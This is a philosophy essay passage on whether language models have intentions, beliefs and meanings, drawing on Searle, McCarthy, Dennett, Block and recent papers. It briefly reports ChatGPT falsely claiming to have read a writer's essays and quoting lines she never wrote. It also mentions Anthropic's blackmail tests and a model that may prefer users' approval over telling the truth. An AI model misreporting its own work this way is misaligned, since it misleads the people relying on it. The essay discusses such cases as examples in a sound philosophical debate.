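The philosopher John Searle drew the distinctions that this view usually relies on. In a 1992 passage, which Cappelen and Dever (2025) quote in *Going Whole Hog*, he compared three sentences. Someone who truthfully says "I am thirsty" is in a real mental state that is about something, namely drinking. Searle called this intrinsic intentionality. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech for a lawn that needs water. This is as-if intentionality, which attributes no mental state. The third sentence reports that a French phrase means "I am very thirsty". The phrase really does mean that, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived.

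Under this scheme, a language model can produce meaningful sentences without wanting anything, just as a library can contain love letters without loving anyone. The words "I want to help" on a screen have derived intentionality, because their meaning comes from people. A user who then says that the model wants to help is speaking figuratively, as people do when they say a lawn is thirsty.

Searle complained in 1980 about McCarthy's willingness to credit thermostats with beliefs. He once asked McCarthy which beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy said there were three: that it was too hot, too cold, or just right. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints the story from one of Searle's later books. Searle thought that the study of the mind has to start from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that gives beliefs to thermostats is thereby refuted. This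 is a good objection to a theory that doesn't distinguish people from thermostats. But Searle assumes that thermostats have no beliefs, which is what McCarthy denied, and he treats "thermostats have beliefs" as false rather than meaningless.

### What the Chinese Room has to show

Searle's main argument comes from the same paper, *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980). He imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes out other shapes, which are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is carrying out a program for answering questions in Chinese, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that carrying out a program is not enough for understanding. He said the same argument would apply to ELIZA and to any other computer simulation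 of the mind.

A sceptic's argument that a machine's meanings come from people requires only the conclusion that running a program is never by itself enough for intentionality. If the program doesn't give the answers their meaning, the obvious candidates are the people who wrote the rulebook and the people who read the answers.

Critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, in which case he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But even then, his failure to understand may not prove that the system doesn't, because one head could hold two sets of abilities, only one of which the man would recognize as his own.

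The argument is also less convincing for aims than for understanding. Suppose the slips of paper record chess moves in a notation the man has never seen. He wins game after game without trying to, since he doesn't know he is playing. Searle could say that the aim of winning belongs to the programmer, who wrote the program to win. But she never wanted the rook on a particular square, and she may be a much weaker player who is asleep during the game and couldn't explain the move. People can give a machine a general purpose without giving it the particular aims it works out along the way. Searle would call those particular aims "as-if", but he can't say they are really the programmer's.

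### Names that assume the answer

People can also credit a machine with an ability by naming part of it after that ability. The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He wrote that a programmer who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is begging the question, and may mislead many people, himself most of all. McDermott advised the programmer to call the loop G0034 instead, and then see whether he could convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

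Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, apply the warning to current terms such as "reasoning" and "chain of thought", the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer. They prefer to say what a system is "good for" rather than what it is "good at", because "good at" suggests that it has skills. They also flatly deny that such systems answer questions. McDermott's advice doesn't support this last claim. He asked for evidence that a piece of code does part of what understanding does, which would be pointless if no code could. Renaming the loop removes an assumption that the programmer has not justified, but the old name might still be accurate.

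Nobody writes an UNDERSTAND loop into a language model, so the wishful names come later, when researchers label what they find. In *The Ghost in the Grammar*, Costa (2026) objects that researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, mapped patterns of activity inside models and then described them as 275 "character archetypes". McDermott's remedy would work here too. The researchers could number the patterns and keep the name "character" for those that turn out to affect the model's behaviour as a character would.

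### Does grammar invent the agent?

Costa thinks the trouble starts earlier, with grammar, and takes the argument from Friedrich Nietzsche. We say that lightning flashes, as if the lightning were one thing and the flash something it does, but there is only the flash. Because our sentences have a subject and a predicate, we tend to add a doer to whatever happens and then credit the doer with a will. Costa thinks we do this when we say "the model wants X" or "the model plans Y". In Costa's view, nothing in the model corresponds to the doer, and there is only a calculation of which words are likely to come next. Researchers therefore put an agent into their descriptions and later mistake it for a finding. Costa reads Anthropic's tests of whether models would resort to blackmail this way.

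Costa also discusses a milder case, in which Anthropic had a model run a small shop under the name "Claudius". The model's instructions described a real business with an owner and an address, but the wholesalers were employees of the company conducting the test. After about a month, Claudius claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, to sign a contract. The next day it announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic described this as an identity crisis. Costa denies that there was anyone to have a crisis, and argues that the model was given instructions that mixed fact and fiction and continued the text accordingly.

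This is a believable account of how a program could write about its blazer without believing it owned one. But Costa came up with it after the event and calls part of it speculative. If Claudius had written only sensible emails, Costa could have said that those also fitted the preceding text, so the account does little to test whether the model had an aim.

The argument from grammar is weaker. "The river flooded the village" has a subject and an active verb, yet nobody concludes that the river meant any harm. Nor does anyone who hears "it is raining" look for an "it". If people suspect a mind behind a chatbot, it is probably because of what the chatbot does and because of verbs such as "want", not because the chatbot is the subject of a sentence.

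Nietzsche thought that people, too, were wrong to infer "there is a thinker" from "there is thought" in their own case, and Costa agrees. But an argument that there is no agent behind anyone's words can't show that machines lack something people have. If "the engineer intended to fix the bug" is still an acceptable way to talk, we need some other reason to reject "the model intended to fix the bug". Costa's other reason is that a model only calculates probable continuations, which is a claim about how models work rather than about grammar.

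### Are a chatbot's sentences meaningless?

Searle's scheme at least allows a machine's words to borrow a meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a language model's words have even that. They argue from two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have intentions of that kind.

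It follows that what a language model prints has no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and would naturally understand her words in a way that makes them true, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has said something false. Her intention seems to decide which "bat" she used. They think this holds for all words, because marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves and people could use them in endlessly many languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention settles which kind of English it is.

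The intention need not be conscious. They use "implicit intention" to mean a connection from an inner representation to behaviour, as when Sita's thought about the animal leads her to say "bat".

They support the second premise by describing how language models work. Software first cuts the text into "tokens", which are often fragments of words, and gives each one a number. "Bat" gets the same encoding whichever kind of bat the text is about. Developers can train the same sort of network on proteins or brain scans, and it has no information about what its numbers stand for. A language model is trained only to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next one. It also picks tokens partly at random, and it may give inconsistent answers to the same question. Sita might also phrase an answer in several ways, but they would all express the same belief.

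Some of these points are weaker than they look. As Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, the network starts with the same encoding of "bat" each time, but then adjusts its representation of each word according to the words around it. During training, it comes to represent "racket" differently near "tennis" than near "din", and there is strong evidence that trained models separate fine-grained senses of words. Training also involves more than predicting text, since developers go on to reward the answers that human raters prefer. The point about proteins would count against brains too, because nerve cells send much the same kind of signal whether it started in the eye or the ear.

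A better reason for doubt is that Sita's sentence expresses a belief she holds, and a model may have no such belief. Whether it does depends on what goes on inside models, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer mostly from how people build and train them. Their argument can't prove that models have no intentions, because that is one of its premises.

They also have to explain why chatbots seem to make sense. Suppose an ant crawling over sand happens to trace the sentence about the bat. A passer-by will read it anyway, in effect pretending that a competent English speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning she finds "ersatz meaning", and they think readers give the same kind of meaning to what chatbots write. Doing so can be useful. If a reader asks whether any mammals can fly and the answer mentions a bat, she will learn something true by taking the word to mean the animal.

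### Meaning without intention

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: chatbot talk is meaningful, talk is meaningful only if it comes from communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, for people as well as chatbots.

Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. Her answer is false, and she loses the point. She never intended to say "rats", so her intention can't have given the word its meaning. Or suppose a doctor accidentally texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message meant for his child. It would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the text meant nothing.

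According to Stone and Stojnić, a speaker selects each word from her mental store mostly without noticing, and the word brings its conventional meaning with it. A history of use going back to whoever coined the word distinguishes it from others that sound the same. Language models also select words, which they learned from text with that history. Stone and Stojnić compare this to a chess program, whose outputs we rightly count as chess moves even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

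The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both think that something inside Sita determines which "bat" she used. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call it an implicit intention, Stone and Stojnić call it the selection of a word, and her remark is false on both accounts. The slips favour Stone and Stojnić. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the quiz contestant at least intended to speak English, but they need a much more specific intention to tell one kind of bat from the other.

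If Stone and Stojnić are right, a chatbot can print a falsehood without anybody having lied. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It printed that it was reading "every word", although it had not retrieved them, and it quoted lines that she had never written. Those statements must have their ordinary meaning to be false, but ChatGPT need not have meant them. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have the intentions needed to mean what they print. Training rewards text that raters like, and the reward may favour certain words rather than any particular message. For example, it may favour a pleasing "Yes" at the start of an answer, whatever comes next. However, this is an argument only against *communicative* intentions, which are intentions to get a message across. A system that reliably produced whatever pleased its user might still have a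 simpler aim.

Guinzburg's case is also awkward for the idea that everything a machine seems to mean or want comes from people. When a railway station sign automatically announces a delay, its designers have decided beforehand what the words report. No designer decided that ChatGPT should make up lines from Guinzburg's essays, and she didn't want it to. A sceptic can say that the made-up lines served no purpose, just as a thermostat serves none when its switch sticks. That is a reasonable reply for a single mistake, but less so if a system took many steps towards something nobody wanted, adjusting each step to the result of the last.

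### "ChatGPT told me"

Cappelen and Dever reject the remaining claim, that chatbots have no communicative intentions. They hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans. They start from the judgments its users constantly make that it has understood and answered them, so they first have to show that users mean this literally.

They point out that we quickly take back a figure of speech when someone questions it. If a man says his refrigerator is angry with him and a friend asks whether refrigerators can be angry, he will say no, the ice machine is broken. But if he says ChatGPT told him how to get from Heathrow to central London and the friend asks whether it really tells him things, he will say yes and describe the directions. We can also say that Simon and ChatGPT both answered our question, which would be odd if only Simon had literally answered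 it.

Cappelen and Dever also disagree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye's suggestion that we are pretending. Pretending takes effort, so people stop after a while, and they can change the rules as they go. Children using sticks as swords can decide whether a broken stick is a broken sword. But nobody gets tired of treating "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as an answer, or decides to treat it as a question about Hitchcock films.

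This is a good argument that people aren't speaking metaphorically or pretending, but it gives little support to the claim that the machine has a mind. Suppose someone says, "The sign told me that the train leaves from platform 4", and a friend asks whether it really told her. She will probably say yes, and could add that the guard told her the same thing. She is speaking literally, yet she doesn't think that the sign has beliefs. "Tell" and "answer" seem to have an undemanding literal sense that applies to anything that gives out information. People who stand by "ChatGPT told me" may only be using that sense.

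Cappelen and Dever also object to a common way of arguing against machine minds, which they call the Game of Lacks. A critic names something that language models lack, such as a body, and says that nothing can think or speak without it. They reply either that the missing thing isn't necessary, which is best proved by a human being who manages without it, or that the model has it after all. If detectives have good evidence that Smith shot Jones, and someone objects with only a guess that Smith doesn't own a gun, the detectives should conclude that he does own one. Likewise, if we can see that Claude answers questions, and answering requires understanding, we should conclude that Claude understands.

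The first reply is a useful check on careless objections. The second works only if the original evidence is strong and relevant. If Claude "answers" in the same sense as a station sign "tells", its answers are no evidence of understanding. Cappelen and Dever would say that a chatbot is far more flexible than a sign, as they say ChatGPT is than ELIZA. That flexibility may well be a good reason to credit a chatbot with a mind, but then the flexibility is the evidence, and the way people talk about the chatbot adds little.

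### Where people's purposes come from

One thing machines are said to lack is intrinsic intentionality. The best-known reply, from Daniel Dennett, is that human purposes also come from a designing process, natural selection. He imagined someone who wants to live to see the twenty-fifth century and has her body put into hibernation. To protect it, she builds a robot that can find energy, avoid danger and make plans she could not have foreseen. On Searle's view, the robot's aims are only derived from hers. But natural selection built us in much the same way, as machines for preserving our genes, so if derived aims rule out intrinsic intentionality in the robot, they should rule it out in us too.

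Cappelen and Dever make a similar point about beliefs. In their example, Alex can think that quarks come in three colours only because other people gave those words their meaning. What she believes on the basis of sight depends on what evolution selected her visual system to represent. If she can have beliefs whose contents come from outside her, then the outside origin of a model's contents doesn't show that the model has no beliefs.

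A sceptic can answer that natural selection has no purposes, so it had none to give us, whereas the hibernating woman and the developers of ChatGPT do have purposes. This difference is real, but it does not seem to count against the machine. Parents may raise a daughter to want to be a doctor and succeed exactly as planned. We might pity her, but we would still say the wish is hers, because it now affects what she does, such as getting up early to study.

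Searle can accept all this, because by "intrinsic" he meant real intentionality, as opposed to the appearance of it and to derived forms "such as sentences, pictures, etc.", and not intentionality free of outside causes. Cappelen and Dever reply that they don't know how to fill in the "etc." so that it includes the states of language models but not ours. Their conclusion that the case for intrinsic intentionality is as strong for models as for us goes too far. Dennett's reply shows only that a machine could have purposes of its own even though people gave them to it. People also gave a thermostat its setting, and we can't tell from that whether the thermostat wants anything.

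### Does this amount to a category error?

Searle thought that some machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine of a special kind. He wrote in the abstract of *Minds, brains, and programs* that "only a machine could think". He held that an artificial mind would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and he did not rule out that people could build one. But he also held that no program, present or future, would be enough by itself. He never said which of the brain's causal powers matter or how to test for them. A computer running a language model is also a physical object with causal powers, and the Chinese Room argument doesn't show whether they are the right ones.

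Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is narrower because it rests on how developers build and train current language models, so a system with a different design would need a new argument. Their second premise may fail if the facts about word senses or training turn out differently. If "the model intends" were a category error like "the number two is blue", the premise would not depend on such facts.

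The philosopher Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, comes closer to the charge of nonsense. She thinks that language models produce meaningful text but lack original (or intrinsic) intentionality, and that "it makes no sense" may therefore be the right verdict on talk of them as understanding. This could be right if category mistakes are failed presuppositions, because "the model understands" might presuppose that the model has original intentionality. But whether a presupposition fails depends on the facts, so Borg needs to establish that models lack original intentionality before she can draw this conclusion.

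## The view that mental terms are earned by prediction

Searle and Borg ask whether a machine's states are really about anything. John McCarthy and Daniel Dennett began instead with what people gain by using mental words. Someone who hears that a neighbour wants to catch a train and believes it leaves at eight can predict roughly when she will leave home, without knowing anything about her brain. McCarthy and Dennett thought that "believes" and "wants" also help people predict what some machines will do, and that this justifies applying the words to those machines.

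### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) asked when someone could properly say that a booking computer knows they want a ticket to Boston and could give them one, but won't. He held that ascribing a belief or an intention to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair it.

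Ascribing mental states to a machine can be legitimate but of little use, as in McCarthy's example of the thermostat. He ascribed to it the three beliefs that Searle later mocked and one goal, that the room should be OK. He did not give it opinions about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, or beliefs about its own beliefs. He also said it need not understand the concept "too cold", because those words belong to our language and not to the thermostat.

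McCarthy agreed that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing these beliefs to it. He chose the example partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy, and partly because a simple machine makes it clear what ascribing beliefs involves. In a later draft, McCarthy (1983) compared leaving out simple systems like thermostats to starting the number system at two, on the grounds that nobody needs numbers to count one thing or none. But mathematicians keep zero and one because arithmetic works better with them, and it is not clear that ascribing beliefs to thermostats improves psychology in the same way.

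McCarthy thought the beliefs we ascribe to a machine should be fairly consistent, should change in response to what the machine detects or infers, and should, together with its goals, account for much of its behaviour. If two sets of beliefs explain a machine equally well, we should prefer the smaller set, so we should ascribe no beliefs to a stone. Complexity alone does not justify ascribing beliefs. A car is more complicated than a thermostat, but McCarthy found it hard to think of any beliefs to ascribe to a car.

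Mental words are more useful when something goes wrong in a larger system. When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether one thermostat mistakenly believed the rooms were cold or another mistakenly believed the water was. In fact, a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't" because a valve was stuck. He gave a similar example of a shared computer that will not run someone's program. Perhaps it believes that the user has used up his quota, or that his program has just run. A programmer can test these guesses while knowing little about the code. Even if he had the complete code, simulating the system might be a billion times too slow.

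McCarthy suggested that a machine intends an action if it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. His thermostat has no beliefs about its own actions, so it doesn't meet this condition. Someone could therefore accept everything he says about the thermostat's beliefs and still deny that it intends to warm the room.

### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) turns the same idea into a general account of prediction. He asks how a person might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, she would work from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, she would work out what its program would make it do, assuming that nothing breaks. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict this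 way. Her best hope of avoiding defeat was to take the intentional stance. She would treat the computer as a rational player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then look for its best move.

We can use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring, whether it contains springs or silicon chips, but only the physical stance lets us predict what the clock will do if someone has filled it with liquid helium. With the intentional stance, we can predict that a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go toward the cheese, even if we have never studied its nerves.

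At this point Dennett did not say that the chess computer really had beliefs. People could call the states they ascribed to it beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots", and their predictions would be the same. Ten years later, Dennett (1981) went much further in *True Believers*, claiming that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and that there is nothing more to believing something than being such a system.

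Dennett explained how a thermostat differs from its owner, since this view seems to treat them as equals. An engineer could take the control mechanism out of a thermostat and use it to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the mechanism makes its states about heat. Strictly, it "believes" only that something is too much one way or the other.

Now suppose the engineer gives the thermostat an eye that can recognize people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. She gives it enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It starts to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and to check the weather stripping. With each addition, its states work together in more ways, and there are fewer other jobs the same machine could do. Eventually we can't imagine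 it working anywhere except in a place very like the one it is in, and then, Dennett thought, we can say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. He saw "no magic moment" at which a thermostat becomes a believer.

The story shows how a difference of degree could become very large, and it gives a reason why a thermostat's states are about so little. It doesn't by itself show that the system at the far end has beliefs. Someone who agrees with Long that beliefs require a living creature could accept every step and still deny that the engineer's heating system believes anything.

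### What makes a pattern real?

Dennett also had to explain why we can learn what exists from a successful way of predicting things. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses the example of a picture of 900 black and white dots, in which every row alternates ten black dots with ten white. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but "ten black, ten white, and so on" is much shorter. If a few dots have the wrong colour, the sender can add a list of exceptions and still save space. As errors increase, the list grows until the description saves no space, and there is no longer a pattern. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

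His larger example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A single rule determines what every cell does next, according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. Mathematicians have proved that an enormous arrangement of cells could work as a general-purpose computer, so such an arrangement could also play chess. To predict White's next move, an observer could calculate the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps, or she could work out White's best move and expect the program to play it. The second method takes far less work and will usually be right, though it fails if the program plays badly or stray cells drift in and disrupt the arrangement.

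The chess player in the Game of Life is only cells obeying a rule, and both the cells and the rule are fully visible. Yet describing it as a chess player is neither false nor redundant. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that "it only predicts the next word" settles what a language model is, but only if describing the model in terms of beliefs and desires saves as much work in predicting its behavior as the chess description does.

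### A cold office and four machines

Suppose a manager wants her office at 21 degrees for a meeting at nine tomorrow, and the boiler fails overnight. For each of the four machines, we can compare what someone could predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it with what they could predict from a mechanical rule of about the same length.

The thermometer on her wall follows a simple rule: its column rises and falls with the temperature. Saying that it believes the office is at 14 degrees predicts the same reading as the rule does. Adding a desire doesn't improve the prediction, because the thermometer does nothing about the cold.

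The thermostat's switch closes when the room is too cold and opens when it is too warm, and this rule predicts that the switch will stay closed all night. McCarthy's description, that the thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it to be OK, makes the same prediction. A person who wanted the office warm would check the boiler, but the thermostat won't, so the description stays accurate only if "wants" means no more here than the rule does. McCarthy pointed out that the same beliefs fit thermostats with quite different internal mechanisms, but the rule fits them too, so the description adds almost nothing to it.

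Some of ELIZA's replies can be predicted from its rule for swapping pronouns but not from a mental description of it. If the manager types "It seems that you froze me", the template from Weizenbaum's example will produce "What makes you think I froze you". Someone who thinks that ELIZA understands the manager and wants to help her would expect a question about the heating. They would also expect ELIZA to be puzzled if she used a made-up verb, but the program would put the verb into the same question.

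Finally, suppose she asks a language model to have the office warm by nine, and it can use the building's heating controls, her calendar and her email. Its first command returns an error. If we treat it as wanting the office warm and believing that the boiler is down, we can predict that it will look for another source of heat or write to the caretaker, and that it will do so tonight rather than at ten tomorrow. If her calendar shows that the meeting has moved upstairs, we can predict that it will try to heat the room upstairs instead or ask her what she wants. We can't predict its exact words, just as Dennett could not predict a politician's.

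The equally short mechanical rule is that the model keeps producing a likely next word, given its training. This is true, but nobody could derive any of those predictions from it without running the network. "If a command fails, try again" is usable, but it doesn't predict the caretaker or the change of room. Adding a rule for every obstacle would soon make the list much longer than the description it was meant to replace. A sceptic could suggest "it does what she asked", which is short and predicts well, but applying it still requires working out what a sensible agent with the model's information would do to get the office warm, which is the intentional stance again.

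The size of the gain depends on how regularly real models behave like this. They sometimes report steps they never took, as ChatGPT did when it claimed to be reading Guinzburg's essays, and each exception makes the description longer. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for stable dispositions to act in language models and find the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) discuss a common argument that models' apparently intelligent behaviour breaks down when the task changes slightly. They think it weighs against generous claims about models' minds without ruling out modest ones. On Dennett's account this is the right thing to argue about, because a pattern that disappears when someone rewords the task is a poor predictor. Still, models now carry out errands like this one so routinely that no other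 rule of similar length predicts nearly as much.

### Does everything become a believer?

Dennett denied that a lectern has beliefs, because attributing them gives us no new power to predict what it will do. He was answering an objection he had raised himself, that anything could count as a believer if prediction is all that matters. Suppose the lectern he was speaking from believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. We would correctly predict that it will stay where it is. Dennett replied that we already knew this and made up the beliefs to fit.

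That rules out lecterns, but Dennett still extended the strategy to clams, to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and even to lightning. An electrician had told him that lightning wants the best path to the ground and can be tricked into taking another. Dennett declined to draw a line between real believers and things we merely find it convenient to treat as believers.

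*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a way to distinguish systems that have beliefs and desires from those that don't. An animal looks for food in many different ways and in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical or physiological explanation covers just those behaviours. They belong together because in each case the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it some. If one mechanical explanation does cover exactly the same behaviours, we don't need the belief and the desire. This rules out the thermostat, because the bending of its metal strip explains every case in which it "tries" to warm the room.

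The condition rules out the thermostat but not language models. Next-word prediction explains everything a language model prints, including its sonnets and its wrong answers, so it doesn't pick out the steps the model takes to warm an office. They have their result in common, a warm office. The electrician probably didn't have this condition in mind when he talked about lightning.

### Block's look-up table

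In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour, all written in advance by its programmers. Whatever a person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would talk as well as its programmers, and anyone who treated it as having beliefs and desires would predict its replies very well. Yet Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, because it only looks up its replies.

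One reply is that nobody could build the table. If each of a hundred remarks had only ten sensible continuations, the table would need 10<sup>100</sup> entries, and the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Dennett made a similar point about designing complex systems in general. Increasing the range of inputs by a tenth can make a machine many times more complicated inside, so anything compact that copes with a wide variety of situations must use a more economical method than a list.

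A language model is far too small to hold Block's table, so when it responds sensibly in a conversation nobody has had before, it must be doing something other than looking the conversation up. It can still have memorized particular answers, which is why testers try to use new questions. But Block's objection was about what intelligence is, so he needed only a machine that could exist in principle. If Block is right that his machine has no beliefs, then having beliefs takes more than being predictable in this way, and Dennett's 1981 claim goes too far.

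McCarthy is less exposed to this objection. He disliked purely behavioural definitions because a belief may never show in what someone does. For example, he might think someone was thick-headed but be too polite to say so. His criteria also ask whether changes inside the machine make sense as changes of belief. The only thing that changes inside Block's machine is its place in its list, and it never uses one stored item to work out another. So predictive success may be very good evidence that a machine has beliefs, but not the same thing as having them. On that view, what goes on inside the machine also matters.

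### Useful descriptions and true ones

False descriptions are often useful. An engineer may treat a planet as if all its mass were at one point and still get an accurate enough result. Critics of Dennett have thought that beliefs, at least in machines, might be simplifications of this kind.

Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything on Wall Street from the motions of particles, without ever thinking of anyone as wanting anything. When a broker orders 500 shares, they foresee every movement of his fingers on the telephone. But if that is all they see, they miss a fact about the market, namely that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect. Likewise, it is a fact about the model in our example that it would have ended up writing to the caretaker whether a leak or a power cut had caused the boiler to fail.

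This is enough to distinguish the intentional stance from astrology, which is also popular and which its users also find helpful. As Dennett observed, people have got rich by selling the patterns astrologers see, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. It does not follow, however, that the pattern is made of beliefs and desires as a wall is made of bricks. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs had to be structures in the head. Dennett thought that this might be true but that the pattern would be real either way.

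Two people might each interpret the same woman's beliefs and desires in a way that predicts her well over many years, yet disagree about some important decision. Each treats the other's successes as noise, and neither can improve on their own interpretation. Dennett accepted the awkward consequence that there might then be no further fact about which of them had found her real beliefs.

Suppose two researchers who worry about misalignment disagree about a model. One thinks it wants to help its users, and the other thinks it wants their approval. The two descriptions predict the same behavior nearly all the time, but they differ in a few cases that matter a great deal, such as when a user would rather not hear the truth. The researchers want to know which description is correct before such a case arises, and they may find it hard to accept that, on Dennett's account, neither may be. *Really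 Real Patterns* (2022) tries to give them more. It proposes judging a pattern by how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having it. If the pattern is really there, a short program can do the interpreting. The answer then depends partly on how the machine works and less on what is convenient for the person describing it.

### Between fiction and belief

A person can use the intentional stance without believing what she says. Readers predict what a character in a novel will do from what he wants, even though they know he doesn't exist. Perhaps someone can likewise use "the model wants the office warm" to predict what the model will do without believing that it wants anything.

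In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) calls this the roleplay view and places it between two others. On the "mindless machines" view, mental descriptions of language models are false and people should not use them. The roleplay view also treats them as false but lets people use them as they do with fiction. Shevlin prefers the third view, which treats language models as "minimal cognitive agents" that have something like beliefs and desires to a limited degree.

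Shevlin argues against the mindless machines view using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it uses and the hardware that carries the procedure out. A correct account of the procedure does not make the other accounts redundant. Shevlin adds that whether "deep" mental concepts apply to a system depends on how it works inside, and that this matters much less for "shallow" concepts such as belief and desire. Block's machine puts that last claim in doubt. Shevlin also sets aside the question of whether a model's states have content in any demanding sense, and he admits that anyone who thinks a mind requires such content, as Searle does, will find the argument incomplete.

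Shevlin has two objections to the roleplay view. The first is that companies now design chatbots to seem human, so users find it hard to keep treating a chatbot's feelings as make-believe. That is a good reason to worry about users, but it doesn't bear on whether the chatbot has those feelings. The second is that a role normally needs someone to play it. An actor who plays a murderer doesn't wish to kill anyone, but he does have wishes. A defender could answer that a cartoon character has nobody inside it, and that a network might produce a character in the same way. But the comparison with fiction gets weaker when a model has tools. A fictional caretaker can't mend a boiler, but a model can send an email that may bring a real caretaker to the building. Because whatever led to the email had a real effect, a story about a character isn't enough to explain it.

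David Chalmers avoids choosing between these views. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that the systems people talk to are "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes it is raining. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that philosophers such as Dennett define belief itself this way. Chalmers uses the definition only for quasi-belief and leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief. Congdon gives the example of Claude, which seems to quasi-believe that animal welfare is important.

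The word "quasi" lets people who disagree about machine minds discuss what a model will do, which is often what they most need to know. Chalmers says that language models are *at least* quasi-agents, so they might have real beliefs too, although "quasi" is easy to misread as "not really". But the word barely helps to distinguish one machine from another, since a thermostat and Block's machine can both have quasi-beliefs. Someone who has shown that a model quasi-wants something therefore still has to say how rich and stable the pattern is.

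### Have the words changed their meaning?

McCarthy said he was partly trying to define mental qualities in terms of the states of a machine, which Ryle had said nobody could or should do. Dennett, who had studied under Ryle, kept closer to his teacher's view that wanting something is not a hidden event behind a person's behaviour. Either approach gives a good answer to the charge that mental descriptions of machines are nonsense, because observation can count for or against these descriptions, as it cannot for "the number two is blue". For example, "The model wants the office warm by nine" would be wrong if the model gave up at the first error or kept trying to heat an empty room after the meeting had moved.

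The objector can reply that the sentence makes sense only because engineers have given "wants" a new meaning. This seems right about the thermostat. If we hear that the manager believes her office is too cold, we expect her to put on a jumper or complain, and perhaps to change her mind when she sees the thermometer. When the same belief is ascribed to a thermostat, we learn about the position of a switch. McCarthy's own condition requires the ascription to express the same information about a machine as about a person, but it expresses only a small part of that information about the thermostat.

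Much more of the ordinary meaning carries over to a language model with tools. If we are told that it wants the office warm, we learn what it will try next, what it will print if someone asks what it is doing, and how it will respond to a correction. We don't learn that it is uncomfortable, but wanting something need not involve any particular feeling. So it is not obvious that "wants" has a new meaning here, and an objector who thinks it does has to say what the old meaning included that the model lacks. Long would say needs of its own, and Searle would say states that are really about something. Both could accept that the model quasi-wants the office warm but deny that it really wants this. That denial would be a claim about the model, and to support it they would need to know more about the model than that it is a machine.

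## Tests that separate a thermometer, a thermostat and an agent

Almost everyone agrees that people have aims and thermometers don't. Both sides of the debate about machine intentions could use a test that draws the line between them based on what a thing does, without referring to life or feelings. Researchers have proposed several such tests since the 1940s, but the tests give different results for the thermostat.

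### Purpose as feedback

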